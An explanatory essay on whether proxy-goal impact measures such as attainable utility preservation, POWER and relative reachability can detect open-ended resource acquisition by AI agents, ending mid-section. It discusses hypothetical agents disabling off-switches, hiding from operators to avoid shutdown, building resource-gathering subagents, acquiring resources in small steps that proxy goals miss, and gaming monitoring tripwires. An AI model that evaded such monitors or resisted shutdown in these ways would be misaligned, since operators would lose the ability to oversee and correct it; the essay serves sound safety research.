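# Can a Finite Set of Proxy Goals Detect Open-Ended Resource Acquisition?

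## Attainable value, proxy goals and gains in power

In AI research, resource acquisition means an agent gaining money, computing power, access to systems, copies of itself or other things that are useful for many goals. It is open-ended when it has no natural stopping point. An agent that needs one more machine to finish an order stops after buying it, but an agent that can always further its goal with another machine has no reason to stop. Safety researchers worry mainly about the open-ended kind, because an agent that keeps gathering resources may end up beyond the control of the people who run it.

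One proposal for detecting open-ended resource acquisition relies on the fact that resources help with almost any goal. An evaluator chooses a short list of goals, which can be unrelated to the agent's task, and works out how well the agent could do on each. If a single action improves how well the agent could do on every goal, the agent has probably gained something of general use. The evaluator does not need to list what counts as a resource or know what the agent is actually pursuing. Researchers disagree about whether a finite list of goals is enough to detect resource acquisition. Their disagreement depends on a few quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

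### The best an agent could do

For example, a software agent might run a small joinery workshop. The workshop's *state* is the money in its account and the timber, tools and orders it has at a given moment. The agent picks an *action*, such as buying timber, cutting a board or doing nothing, and the workshop moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *reward function* $R$ gives each state a number. If it gives 1 to every state in which a chair is leaving the shop and 0 to all others, it expresses the goal of delivering chairs. A *policy* $\pi$ is a complete rule for choosing an action in every state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count by giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a reward loses half its weight after about 173 steps.

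The *attainable value* of a goal is the most discounted reward that any policy could be expected to collect from the present state $s$:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

A second version fixes the first action. If the agent does $a$ now and afterwards acts as well as possible for $R$, it can expect

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right],$$

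where $s'$ is the state that follows. Many papers call both quantities attainable utility.

An agent has an attainable value for $R$ even if it doesn't pursue $R$. The workshop agent makes chairs, but there is still a definite answer to how well it could restore boats. Attainable value also differs from what the agent already has. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay that sets out an early form of the method described here, distinguishes the dollars a person has from the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

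### Why resources should lift many goals together

An agent can use money, computing power and access for nearly any purpose, whereas a jig that holds chair legs helps only with making chairs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, explains that more computing power lets an agent perform more operations, run larger swarms, reason in more steps and keep more in memory, and that an agent with none cannot run at all. The paper treats permission to pass a gate as a resource in the same sense. Alex Turner, who developed much of the theory, explained the intuition in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that death would stop an agent from doing either of two unrelated things, while becoming faster would probably help it do both.

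Attainable value is the maximum value over the policies open to the agent. Mathematics guarantees only that adding policies cannot lower this maximum under certain conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the old policies must keep their values and carry no new penalty. The maximum might not rise even then. Real acquisition also takes time, uses resources and may provoke other people to respond, so buying a machine can leave the agent worse placed for some goals.

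How much a list of proxy goals can detect depends on how the agent's options grow. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents those options as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can bring about, and distinguishes two ways the set can grow. In the weaker case, the agent keeps every lottery it had and gains others. At least some goals then become easier to achieve, but others may not. In the stronger case, the set grows "in every direction", and every goal that ranks some outcomes above others becomes strictly easier to achieve. An evaluator could then detect the gain with any one such goal, though the change might be slight. An evaluator who relies on a single goal is therefore in effect assuming the stronger case. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might expand an agent's options in this way, but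 grants that this involves a good deal of idealisation, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

### Power as an average

If resources raise attainable value on many goals, a natural measure of power is the average over all of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They draw reward functions from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and set

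$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the agent is already in that state, and power should reflect only its ability to shape future ones. The fraction in front turns the discounted sum into something like an average reward per step. Without it, the sum would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

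Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave state $s$ collects a total discounted reward of $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $R(s)$ and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $R(s)$, which averages 1/2, so the formula gives the agent a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead stay or move permanently to one other state, it will choose the state with the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the additional option raises the agent's power from 1/2 to 2/3.

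A state's measured power depends on the distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the weight lies on the goal of being in a particular dead-end state, that state has the greatest possible power. Empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future observations, can be measured without choosing goals. But using it also involves an arbitrary choice, because its value can change with how the designer encodes the actions.

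No evaluator can average over every goal in a realistic environment. What remains practical is a sample.

### From an average to a finite list

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed such a list for a neighbouring purpose, which was to stop agents from doing irreversible damage while pursuing a badly specified goal. The designer supplies a finite set of reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ alongside the agent's own. They call these auxiliary reward functions. *Proxy goals* is a plainer name, since the evaluator uses them only to measure with, and the whole list is the *proxy set*. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, compares each action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

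$$\text{scaled penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator sums how much the action changes attainable value on each proxy goal. The denominator is the value the agent could attain on all of them after doing nothing. Dividing by it makes the result independent of the units of the rewards.

Suppose the workshop agent has three proxy goals: fitting kitchens, restoring boats and making toys. On a scale where 1 means full reward at every step, their attainable values are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50 if the agent does nothing. A general-purpose milling machine is for sale at an auction that closes today. Buying it would raise the values to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, with the price already taken into account. Each goal gains 0.30, for a total of 0.9. Dividing this by 1.2, the total attainable value if the agent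 does nothing, gives a scaled penalty of 0.75. The evaluator can therefore detect that the agent gained something useful for all three goals without having any information about what a milling machine is.

The penalty is closely related to power. When rewards depend only on the state, the reward for the present state appears in both $Q$ terms and cancels, leaving the discounted difference between the values of the two possible next states. If every state has the same mean reward, averaging this difference over goals drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ gives the change in POWER multiplied by $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. The average change over a random sample of proxy goals therefore estimates the gain in power, up to this factor.

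AUP, however, takes the absolute value of each change before adding them. An action that makes the boat goal easier by 0.30 and the toy goal harder by 0.30 leaves the average unchanged but adds 0.6 to the numerator. *Towards a New Impact Measure* counts a general gain in ability as impact, and also opportunity cost, where resources committed to one goal are no longer free for others. An evaluator looking only for acquisition would want to keep the sign of each change.

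Turner and colleagues count increases in attainable value as well as losses because a measure that counted only losses would not detect an agent hiding to avoid shutdown. Suppose that the operators will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve none of the proxy goals, so hiding from its operators raises its attainable values compared with inaction.

### What doing nothing leaves open

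The penalty depends on what the designer treats as inaction. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted could encourage it to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal would be penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole, so it might collect its reward and then throw the vase away. Turner and colleagues therefore make a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step, which penalizes the agent once for each change.

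That choice can understate the gain from acquiring a resource, because attainable value assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step onward, including any purchase that is still available. The example needs an auction because, if the milling machine were on permanent sale, the attainable values after doing nothing would already include buying it tomorrow, and buying it today would look like a gain of one day.

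*Conservative Agency* contains the same effect with an off-switch. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only proxy goal is to stay on. At $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The measured difference is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The paper's remedy is to have the agent do nothing for several further steps in both branches before comparing them, by which time the agent that waited has been shut down. This works because the chance to disable the switch expires, but it helps much less when the opportunity remains, as with a machine that stays in the shop window.

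The idea is still used in modified forms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts it for agents that cannot see the whole state. This version measures the average absolute change in a finite set of auxiliary utilities as the agent's beliefs shift. Keeping that change small takes priority over the task but ranks below deference to humans, preservation of the off-switch and truthfulness.

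### A penalty and a tripwire

An evaluator can put the scaled penalty to work inside the agent's objective or outside it. AUP puts it inside. The agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \times \text{scaled penalty}(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the deterrent. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, buying the milling machine costs the workshop agent about 0.50, half the reward for delivering a chair. It pays once. If the machine yields even one more chair within the next 170 steps or so, the purchase is still worth making, and only a larger $\lambda$ would prevent it.

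A *tripwire* monitors the agent without changing its objective. Someone outside the agent computes the same number and raises an alarm or halts the agent when the number crosses a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the purchase of the milling machine, no matter how many chairs it was expected to produce. The difficulty is then choosing the threshold, because a workshop that takes on legitimate work also buys tools.

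The two uses differ most in how much pressure they put on the measurement. An agent that maximises reward minus a penalty searches for plans with high reward and a low measured change, so it favours any plan that brings a large gain the proxy goals miss. *Towards a New Impact Measure* opens with a strict requirement, taken from an older text, that a measure inside an advanced agent must leave no clever strategy for evading it. A tripwire can tolerate more gaps as long as the agent has no incentive to look for them. The agent has that incentive once it can foresee the alarm and a halt would reduce its reward.

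A different plan for the workshop agent raises attainable value for chairs, the agent's own goal, from 0.20 to 0.95, but leaves kitchens, boats and toys at exactly 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is the scaled penalty. This means the plan isn't penalized at any value of $\lambda$ or detected by any threshold above zero.

Those figures would fit a very good jig for chair legs, a narrow improvement that an evaluator should allow. They would also fit something worse, such as the kind of subagent Stuart Armstrong has described, a second agent built to gather resources for the first. Adding chairs to the proxy set would reveal the jump, but it would also flag the jig. In the AXRP interview, Turner thought there might be a way to penalise an agent for greatly increasing its ability to pursue its main goal without penalising it for doing the work, but he did not have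 one.

The plan could not score zero if the list were unlimited. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers all computable utility functions over histories of actions and observations, and proves that an action which changes attainable value for the agent's own goal must change it for at least one other. That other goal need not be one of the listed goals about kitchens, boats and toys. A finite list needs *coverage*, the extent to which any gain in power must change attainable value for at least one proxy goal. The question is therefore whether some plans bring an agent real power without changing attainable value for any goal on the list, and whether a capable agent would find them. Turner's results with randomly drawn goals suggest that such plans may be rare, but Armstrong's subagent example shows how to construct one.

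## The case that a few goals are enough, even random ones

Alex Turner expects such plans to be rare because he thinks it hardly matters which goals are in the proxy set. *Towards a New Impact Measure* theorizes that different goals draw on "a common utility achievement currency of power". If that holds generally, an evaluator could pick a few goals at random and still notice any large gain in power.

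The off-switch gives the cleanest example. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off with probability $p$ unless it disables the switch now. The essay scores every goal at zero once the agent is off. Let $v_i$ be the value the agent could attain on proxy goal $i$ if it stayed on. Doing nothing leaves it with $(1-p)v_i$ and disabling the switch gives it $v_i$, so the scaled penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_i p\,v_i}{\sum_i (1-p)\,v_i} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

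The $v_i$ cancel, so at $p = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 whether the list contains kitchens, boats and toys or a single random reward function, provided the agent could score something on it. This assumes the score is zero once the agent is off. If a goal counts restored boats in the world, other people may keep restoring them after the agent is off, and the $v_i$ then cancel only approximately.

Resources don't multiply every attainable value by the same factor either, so the claim about them is looser. A large general gain in resources should change how well nearly every goal can be achieved, while a narrow gain should affect only a few. The essay contrasts a tweak that makes an algorithm better at its current task with the invention of a powerful, widely applicable optimization algorithm, which would help with almost anything. It also argues that if an action has a large impact in a sense that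 doesn't depend on human values, the reason should be fairly simple to state and should apply to many other utility functions. That is plausible, but "many" here means many among simple goals, and the goals an evaluator generates at random may not be simple.

Turner also expected random goals to work better as agents became more capable. For a weak agent on a factory floor, the essay recommends goals connected to the floor, such as cleaning or stacking pallets, because such an agent won't model how its abilities to achieve different goals are related. A more capable agent will, so a few goals defined over its observations should be enough. The early experiments were somewhat encouraging even for simple agents. Turner told AXRP that these experiments used uniformly random reward functions, and in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got useful behaviour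 from just one such function in worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

### No free attainable utility

The 2018 essay supports the theory with its "no free attainable utility" theorem. If an action $a$ changes attainable value for the agent's own utility function $u_A$, it must also change attainable value for at least one other function in a set $U$. This set contains every computable utility function that scores histories between 0 and 1, and attainable value is the best expected score within a fixed number of steps.

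The essay's proof begins with the case where $a$ raises attainable value for $u_A$. The agent controls its own actions whether it chooses $a$ or $\varnothing$, so the increase must come from what it expects to observe. Some observation that scores highly on $u_A$ must be more likely after $a$ than after $\varnothing$. Attainable value then also rises for any other utility function that scores this observation highly, and at least one such function exists. The argument for a decrease is similar.

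A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* pointed out that this proof never defines "scores highly", and that an action that makes a good observation more likely can also make a bad one more likely, so the other function need not gain. The commenter instead constructed a function $u$ directly. It is 1 for every history that continues with $a$ and 0 for every history that continues with $\varnothing$, so its attainable value is 1 after $a$ and 0 after inaction, whatever $a$ is.

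This repairs the theorem but leaves it with very little content. The constructed goal is effectively "have done $a$", and such a goal exists for sweeping the floor just as it does for buying a milling machine. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with Turner, objected that the theorem is trivial for goals defined over whole histories. He thought it showed that the penalty biases an agent towards inaction, not that it measures impact.

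The theorem makes no exception for goals defined over only the later part of a history, though Shah thought these might be different. Halving every score in the agent's own utility function gives a different computable utility function, whose attainable value changes whenever the original's does. The "other goal" in the theorem can therefore be a rescaled copy of the agent's own goal.

A detector needs a much stronger statement, in which the list comes before the action:

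$$\underbrace{\forall a\;\exists u \in U}_{\text{the theorem}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\exists\,\{u_1,\dots,u_n\}\;\forall a\;\exists i}_{\text{what a proxy set needs}}$$

In the theorem, the goal may depend on the action, but the evaluator has to fix the goals in advance, and they have to work for every action that brings real power. The workshop plan that improves only chairs satisfies the theorem because it changes the value of "deliver chairs, at half marks", but that goal isn't on the evaluator's list.

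Shah pointed out that the theorem might fail even for an infinite set of goals if the set left out some computable ones. Turner agreed, but said there were informal reasons, to do with power, to expect the result to hold in the real world for many finite sets. So the case for a short list depends on power being useful for many different goals, not on the theorem.

### Why most goals favour open options

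Turner and colleagues later strengthened the idea of a common currency by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

In a small version, the workshop agent chooses between two leases. One building has room only for a toy line. The other can take either a boat line or a kitchen line, and the agent can decide which after it moves in. Whatever line it sets up is permanent, and the agent cares only about the long run, so a reward function is three numbers, one for each line. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned in six ways. The toy building is better in the two where toys get the 3, and the flexible building is better in the other four.

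The symmetry is a swap of toys and boats. Whenever toys have the highest reward, swapping the two rewards gives boats the highest, which favours the flexible building. So every assignment that favours the toy building has a partner that favours the flexible one, and the assignments that give kitchens the highest reward favour the flexible building too. This works for any three numbers. With 1, 1 and 0, there are only three distinct assignments. One favours the flexible building and the other two are ties.

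In the general version, one state has at least as many options as another if states can be relabelled, by swapping pairs, so that every option worth having in the second state becomes an option in the first. Turner and colleagues take any distribution over goals and consider all the distributions they can get from it by reassigning rewards to states. At least as many of these distributions give the first state higher POWER than the second as give it lower POWER. A similar result holds for how often actions are optimal. Both results hold at every discount factor, but they concede that few environments have symmetries exact enough for the results to apply.

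Their most widely applicable theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, and it compares only the patterns in which an agent can end up. An agent that is shut down can usually only stay off, which counts as one pattern. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends on a single "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

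The paper proves less about resources. Extrapolating from their results, the authors conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. An evaluator who wants to detect resource acquisition is relying on this conjecture.

### What a random goal would show

An evaluator with three proxy goals needs to know how attainable value changes on a goal drawn at random, but the theorems describe only what optimal agents tend to do and how averages over goals compare.

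Suppose the agent in the two-lease example moves from the toy building to the flexible one, and each line's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Average attainable value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the agent has gained power by the standard definition. But attainable value falls whenever toys have the highest of the three rewards, so an evaluator with a single random goal would register a loss a third of the time. Taking absolute values, as AUP does, would not distinguish gain from loss, because moving back to the toy building produces the same absolute changes.

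Random goals do better when the agent keeps its old options and adds new ones. Suppose it can already bring about $k$ outcomes, gains $m$ more, and every outcome has an independent random reward. Attainable value rises only if the best of the $k+m$ outcomes is a new one, which happens on a fraction

$$\frac{m}{k+m}$$

of goals. An agent that goes from 10 outcomes to 1,000 raises attainable value on 99% of them, and one random goal would almost certainly be enough. This is the common-currency argument at its best. An agent that goes from 1,000 outcomes to 1,010 raises it on about 1%.

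Whether a gain is large therefore depends on what the agent already has. This matters because open-ended acquisition can proceed in small steps. An agent that adds 1% to its options at a time will double them in about 70 steps, and at each step about 99% of random goals will show no change. An evaluator who compared the beginning with the end would see improvement on half of the goals. The model is a hard test for random goals, since it assumes that all outcomes are unrelated. It also leaves out gains, such as extra money, that can improve the agent's chances on every goal at once.

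An average can also be misleading when a few goals gain a great deal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER is a mean, while the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median. Suppose an action raises attainable value by 0.9 on one goal in ten and lowers it by 0.05 on the rest. Attainable value rises by 0.045 on average, but three goals drawn at random would all show a loss 73% of the time.

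### A proxy set with one goal

If power is useful for almost any goal, one well-chosen goal might be enough to measure it. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise, and describes this as measuring power directly. The agent only has to remain on to get this reward, so its attainable value depends only on how well it could protect itself. The essay also suggests using the agent's own goal as the only proxy, which would deter the agent from becoming much better at its task.

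Turner thought the survival goal was a good proxy because almost every other goal requires the agent to stay on. Money can pay for electricity, copies on other machines can outlast a shutdown, and control over the operators can prevent one, so the main kinds of resource acquisition all raise the survival goal's attainable value. The goal also requires no information about human values. Turner judged that using it would correctly penalize accumulating resources, escaping deactivation and taking over the world. He thought it would cover all the classic catastrophe scenarios if the comparison were longer, with the agent waiting a week after either acting or doing nothing.

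Its weakness as a measuring instrument is that it has a ceiling. Let $q$ be the chance of shutdown at each step when the agent protects itself as well as it can. Attainable value is then

$$V^*_{\text{on}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.996$ and $q = 0.001$, this is about 200. Reducing the risk $q$ to 0.0001 raises it to about 244, a gain of 22%. Removing the risk raises it to 250, a further gain of only 2.5%.

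Turner suspected that most of the danger lies in the last part of the range. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. An evaluator would therefore have to worry about small changes near the maximum. An agent whose operators trust it completely may already be near the maximum. It could then acquire a data centre without becoming any safer from shutdown, and the survival goal would not detect the acquisition. Turner came to think that a sufficiently capable agent could game the measurement even where a gain should be detectable.

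### Whether power is one quantity

The common-currency argument assumes that an agent can have more or less power in general, as a person can have more or less money. Tarsney disputes this. He considers agents whose utility functions are drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function and almost never makes an agent indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose. For some pairs of situations, the more likely choice depends on what sort of goals the agent has.

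His proof compares two abilities. An agent with a *veto* can rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. An agent with a *boost* can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the attainable value for each agent when there are ten outcomes, and for an agent with no influence, which faces all ten with equal probability.

| Kind of goal | No influence | Veto | Boost |
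|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, nine score 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent random scores from 0 to 1, on average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Easy-to-please agents want the veto, to protect themselves from the one bad outcome, and hard-to-please agents want the boost. Independent scores drawn from a uniform distribution slightly favour the boost, but another equally impartial distribution would favour the veto.

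The result weakens detection less than it might suggest. Both abilities raise attainable value on both kinds of goal, so an evaluator who compares the agent with one that has no influence will always see some gain, though it may be small. The veto adds 0.10 on an easy-to-please goal and about 0.01 on a hard-to-please one, while the boost adds 0.15 on the hard-to-please goal and under 0.02 on the easy one. With a tripwire at 0.05, an evaluator whose proxy goals were all of one kind would miss one of the two abilities. Detection therefore depends on which goals are in the proxy set, and if they are drawn at random, it depends on the distribution someone chose to draw them from.

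Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could be in a better situation. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the options available, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power, and where pursuing power carries risks and closes off other good options, such as a quiet private life.

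An agent that gains near-absolute power can achieve nearly the maximum on every proxy goal, so its score should rise on any goal where it had room to improve. Random goals are therefore most reliable for detecting the largest acquisitions. An evaluator would want to detect resource acquisition much earlier, while the agent is still making partial gains that help with some goals more than others.

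David Thorstad's objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concern a different step. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals, the claim that many agents will pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the theorems don't establish the strongest claim, because they mostly concern avoiding shutdown and there is no argument leading from that to taking control of humanity's resources.

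A detector needs only the weakest of these claims, that money helps with most goals. If that is true, attainable value will rise when an agent gets money, whether or not agents generally want it. If Thorstad's doubts are justified, open-ended resource acquisition will be rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Much the same is true of his complaint about counting reward functions. Perhaps most rearrangements of an agent's values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, and training may have made the rearranged ones very unlikely. This is a strong criticism of a forecast, but it has little force against an evaluator who draws proxy goals at random, since those goals don't have to resemble anything the agent might want.

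One of Thorstad's examples is a direct problem for random proxy goals. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state might be a different internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either capable agents would enter Dreamland, which gives their designers an easy safeguard, or they would recognise that its states are similar and value them similarly, which means that counting states was a poor guide to agents' choices. Thorstad leans towards the latter.

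Random rewards don't reflect how alike Dreamland's states are. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and each gets an independent reward between 0 and 1, the best reward available to an agent inside it averages about 0.999, compared with 2/3 for an agent outside that can choose between two lasting states. The measurement would treat an agent that can only count sheep as close to all-powerful. An evaluator can just as easily miss a real gain in power. If the evaluator's description of the world has one state for "the agent controls some servers", an agent that goes from ten servers to ten thousand stays in the same state, and goals defined over those states can't show the difference, however many the evaluator draws.

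## The case that the goals must be chosen to cover what matters

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed one of the main alternatives to AUP, accepts that a finite list of goals could work but doubts that a randomly chosen one would. A detailed description of the real world consists mostly of things nobody cares about, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. She argues that random goals over such a description would mostly reward particular arrangements of molecules, so changes in their attainable value would reveal little about money or access.

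A small model shows how goals that include irrelevant details could hide a large gain in ability. Suppose that ten conditions of the workshop matter to people, that its air has a million possible arrangements, and that a random goal gives every combination of condition and arrangement its own reward between 0 and 1. An agent that could bring about only one of the ten conditions gains the ability to bring about all ten. If the goals ignore the air, average attainable value rises from 0.50 to 0.91. If they include it, an agent with no control over the molecules gets the average of a million random rewards in each condition. These averages are all so close to 0.5 that choosing among ten of them adds only about 0.0004. An agent with full control of the molecules could already find an arrangement worth about 0.999999, so it gains less than a millionth. In both cases, a small error in estimating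 attainable value would hide the gain.

Limiting an agent's senses would remove some of this noise, because an agent that can't perceive air molecules can't have goals that depend on their positions. But people also have trouble perceiving some things that matter to them, such as poisonous gas in a room, so Krakovna thought designers might not want to restrict an agent to human perception. She doubted that anyone could filter out irrelevant factors automatically. In her AXRP interview, she said it was probably impossible to build a measure that was both useful and independent of human values.

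Krakovna suggests choosing proxy goals that reward a broad sample of what people care about, and relying on the measurement to generalise to the rest. The list of goals only has to be easier to produce than a full account of human values. She points to a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues that infers preferences from the agent's starting state. It assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

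### Goals about what the agent observes

Turner replied that Krakovna was picturing the wrong kind of goal, because the goals in *Towards a New Impact Measure* score histories of actions and observations rather than configurations of the world. He wrote that although the state of the solar system determines what a calculator displays, the calculation isn't about the solar system.

One of his examples is an agent in a room where part of a wall gets painted yellow. The agent's proxy goals give random weights to the pixels of its camera. Even if a goal penalizes yellow pixels, the agent's attainable value hardly changes, because it can look at another part of the room. An agent that took control of its surroundings could put almost anything in front of the camera, so its attainable value should rise for nearly all of these goals.

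The essay concedes that most computable goals have little to do with human concerns, but Turner suspected that the penalty would still capture shifts in power. Some goals give the same score whatever happens, and others have scores that jump arbitrarily after one specific history. For the rest, more effort brings a better score, and the essay argues that an agent's ability to obtain the observations these goals reward should increase with its resources.

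This reply deals with the molecules but makes the measurement depend on the agent's sensors. An agent that can already feed its camera any picture has close to the maximum attainable value on every pixel goal, so acquiring a data centre would add almost nothing. If the camera shows only a workbench, a thousand extra servers might not change which pictures the agent can obtain. Turner's later essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* accepts a related condition, that a description of the world must be able to represent what one cares about and can't be so crude that everything is a single state. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), Turner also said that introducing AUP over all utility functions had been a mistake. By then he preferred to penalise an agent for becoming more or less able to achieve its own goal.

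### Which goals a model can express

The choice of states determines which goals an evaluator can write down. In a forum discussion of Turner's theorems, a commenter described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including anything the chatbot writes after the customer has closed the browser window. No two sequences of messages lead to the same state, so the possible conversations form a tree with the same number of branches at every point.

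If every state in this tree has an independent random reward, POWER is the same everywhere. With two possible messages, the agent always chooses between two new states, and the better of their rewards averages 2/3. This is true whether the agent has just greeted the customer or tricked them into revealing a password.

Turner agreed that POWER is constant in this model and saw no problem with that, because nothing that happens to the customer changes which messages the agent can send. The commenter objected that the agent might use a message to hack the customer's computer and then take control of many others. Adding a log of the agent's actions to the state also turns any environment into such a tree, and it would be strange if a log that affects nothing could remove the advantage of having resources.

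Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* answers a version of this argument in which the log is a blog that nobody reads. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and the transitions between them. Turner argues that an agent's design and its task determine the model. If Pac-Man's "game over" screen were 5 googolplex different states, most reward functions would favour dying, but the number of states depends on how the agent encodes what it sees, and the agent does not encode the screen that way.

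That may settle which model describes a particular agent, but an evaluator still has to decide which goals to use with it. In the forum, Turner pointed out that goals carried over from the original environment don't depend on the log, so they favour the same actions as before. Drawing new random goals over the logged states causes the problem, because almost all of them will reward details of the log. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the goals instead. For example, if the state also records the company's bank balance, the goal "the company has been paid" gives the same reward for every conversation that ends in payment, and its attainable value can rise when the chatbot gets a password.

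Krakovna later worked out a general condition for when a measurement stays the same under a change of description. The evaluator uses the coarsest description that still separates any two situations with different true rewards. A goal defined on it, such as having a vase in the room, keeps the same attainable value if someone refines the description to distinguish green vases from blue ones. A random goal drawn over the refined description might reward only blue vases and give a different result. However, the evaluator needs to know which differences matter to people to find the coarsest description.

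### Twenty billion questions

One way to avoid missing anything important is to track a very large number of variables. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world in which an AI is switched on with the world in which it isn't, using a list of variables that the designer makes as varied as possible. The list could include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions if not billions of variables, and call this approach "twenty billion questions".

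Worlds that agree on every variable count as the same. If $V$ is the full list of values, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any particular list $v$:

$$R = \max_v \left|P(V=v \mid X) - P(V=v \mid \neg X)\right|.$$

Nobody has to measure the variables precisely, because the AI only estimates how their probabilities differ between the two worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disrupting some of the variables. Each added variable should make evasion harder, since a plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

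The penalty measures changes in the world, in either direction, rather than changes in what the agent could achieve. If an AI bought computing power and left it idle, the penalty would detect this only through traces such as changes in prices. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to whatever values it wanted, so the method has to detect it before it becomes that powerful. They also exclude variables too closely connected to whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption, which an evaluator looking for resource acquisition would particularly want to track.

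Adding variables can even weaken this formula. Suppose an event had an even chance of happening and the AI makes it certain. If that event is the only variable, the penalty is 0.5. With nine more independent even-chance variables, there are 1,024 possible lists, each with a probability of about 0.001. The AI's action changes each probability by about 0.001, so the penalty falls to that amount. Adding up the changes and halving the total would give 0.5 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one option and suggest that softer versions could work.

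Their paper also describes something closer to a proxy set. This version replaces the variables with a large collection of utility functions and measures how much having the AI on changes the expected value of any of them. An AI or some other superintelligence could select a class of functions likely to contain everything humans may care about, and the designers would add various others to cover vulnerabilities they hadn't thought of. They would then have to trust whatever made the selection. Because the formula uses expected value instead of attainable value, idle resources would still count only if they changed the likely future.

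### One goal for every state

Krakovna's own method generates the list automatically. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give each state a goal of its own, which is to reach that state. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

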